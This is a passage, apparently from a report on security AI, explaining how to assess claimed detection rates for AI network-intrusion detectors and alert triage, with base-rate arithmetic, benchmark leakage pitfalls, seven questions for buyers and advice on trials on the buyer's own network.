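Language models might also help with alert triage, deciding which alerts an analyst should examine. Suppose a model keeps 95% of the correct alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 95% of the alerts it kept would be correct. Applied to the 10,098 daily alerts in the earlier example, it would keep 94 correct alerts and 500 false ones, so 16% would be correct. That is a large improvement on the 1% before triage, but the model would also dismiss five real attacks a day.

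A triage benchmark could easily contain the same faults as a traffic benchmark. One attack can set off dozens of alerts with the same addresses and file names, and a random split would put some in training and others in the test. The records might also include notes that an analyst wrote after deciding whether the alert was real. To avoid these faults, researchers would have to put all alerts from an incident in either training or the test, test on incidents later than those in training, and remove anything written after the analyst's decision.

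A success story cannot replace such a test. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The bank can verify that this happened, but one success is not enough to estimate how many frauds the model would miss or how many honest transfers it would flag.

### Questions to ask about a claimed detection rate

A buyer, official or journalist does not need access to the model to ask the following questions.

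1. What is the percentage a percentage of? It could be the share of attacks detected, the share of alerts that are right, or the share of all flows labelled correctly.
2. How many false alerts would there be each day on a network of this size? The vendor should give the number at the same setting that produced the detection rate, because a detector can have a high detection rate at one setting and few false alarms at another.
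3. Where did the malicious and the harmless traffic come from? If they came from different places, the vendor should show that the detector does not simply recognise the place.
4. What did the test data have in common with the training data? Shared flows, machines, servers, incidents or malware families can all raise the score. Some overlap is acceptable if the buyer's network will have it too.
5. How well does a simple method do on the same test? A blacklist or a small decision tree may catch most of the same attacks at a much lower cost.
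6. What happens when the vendor retrains the detector without addresses and server names? A large loss is not necessarily a fault, but the buyer then knows that the detector may need retraining when those details change.
7. Who designed and paid for the test, and can the buyer read the full report?

The best evidence is a trial on the buyer's own network, in which the detector raises alerts but blocks nothing. Analysts can check a random sample of the alerts to estimate how many are right. They cannot get the detection rate from this sample, because it does not show how many attacks the detector missed. To estimate it, the buyer can have a security team stage attacks without telling the vendor which ones or when. The result will apply only to attacks like those the team chose, so the team should include some that the vendor has not seen.
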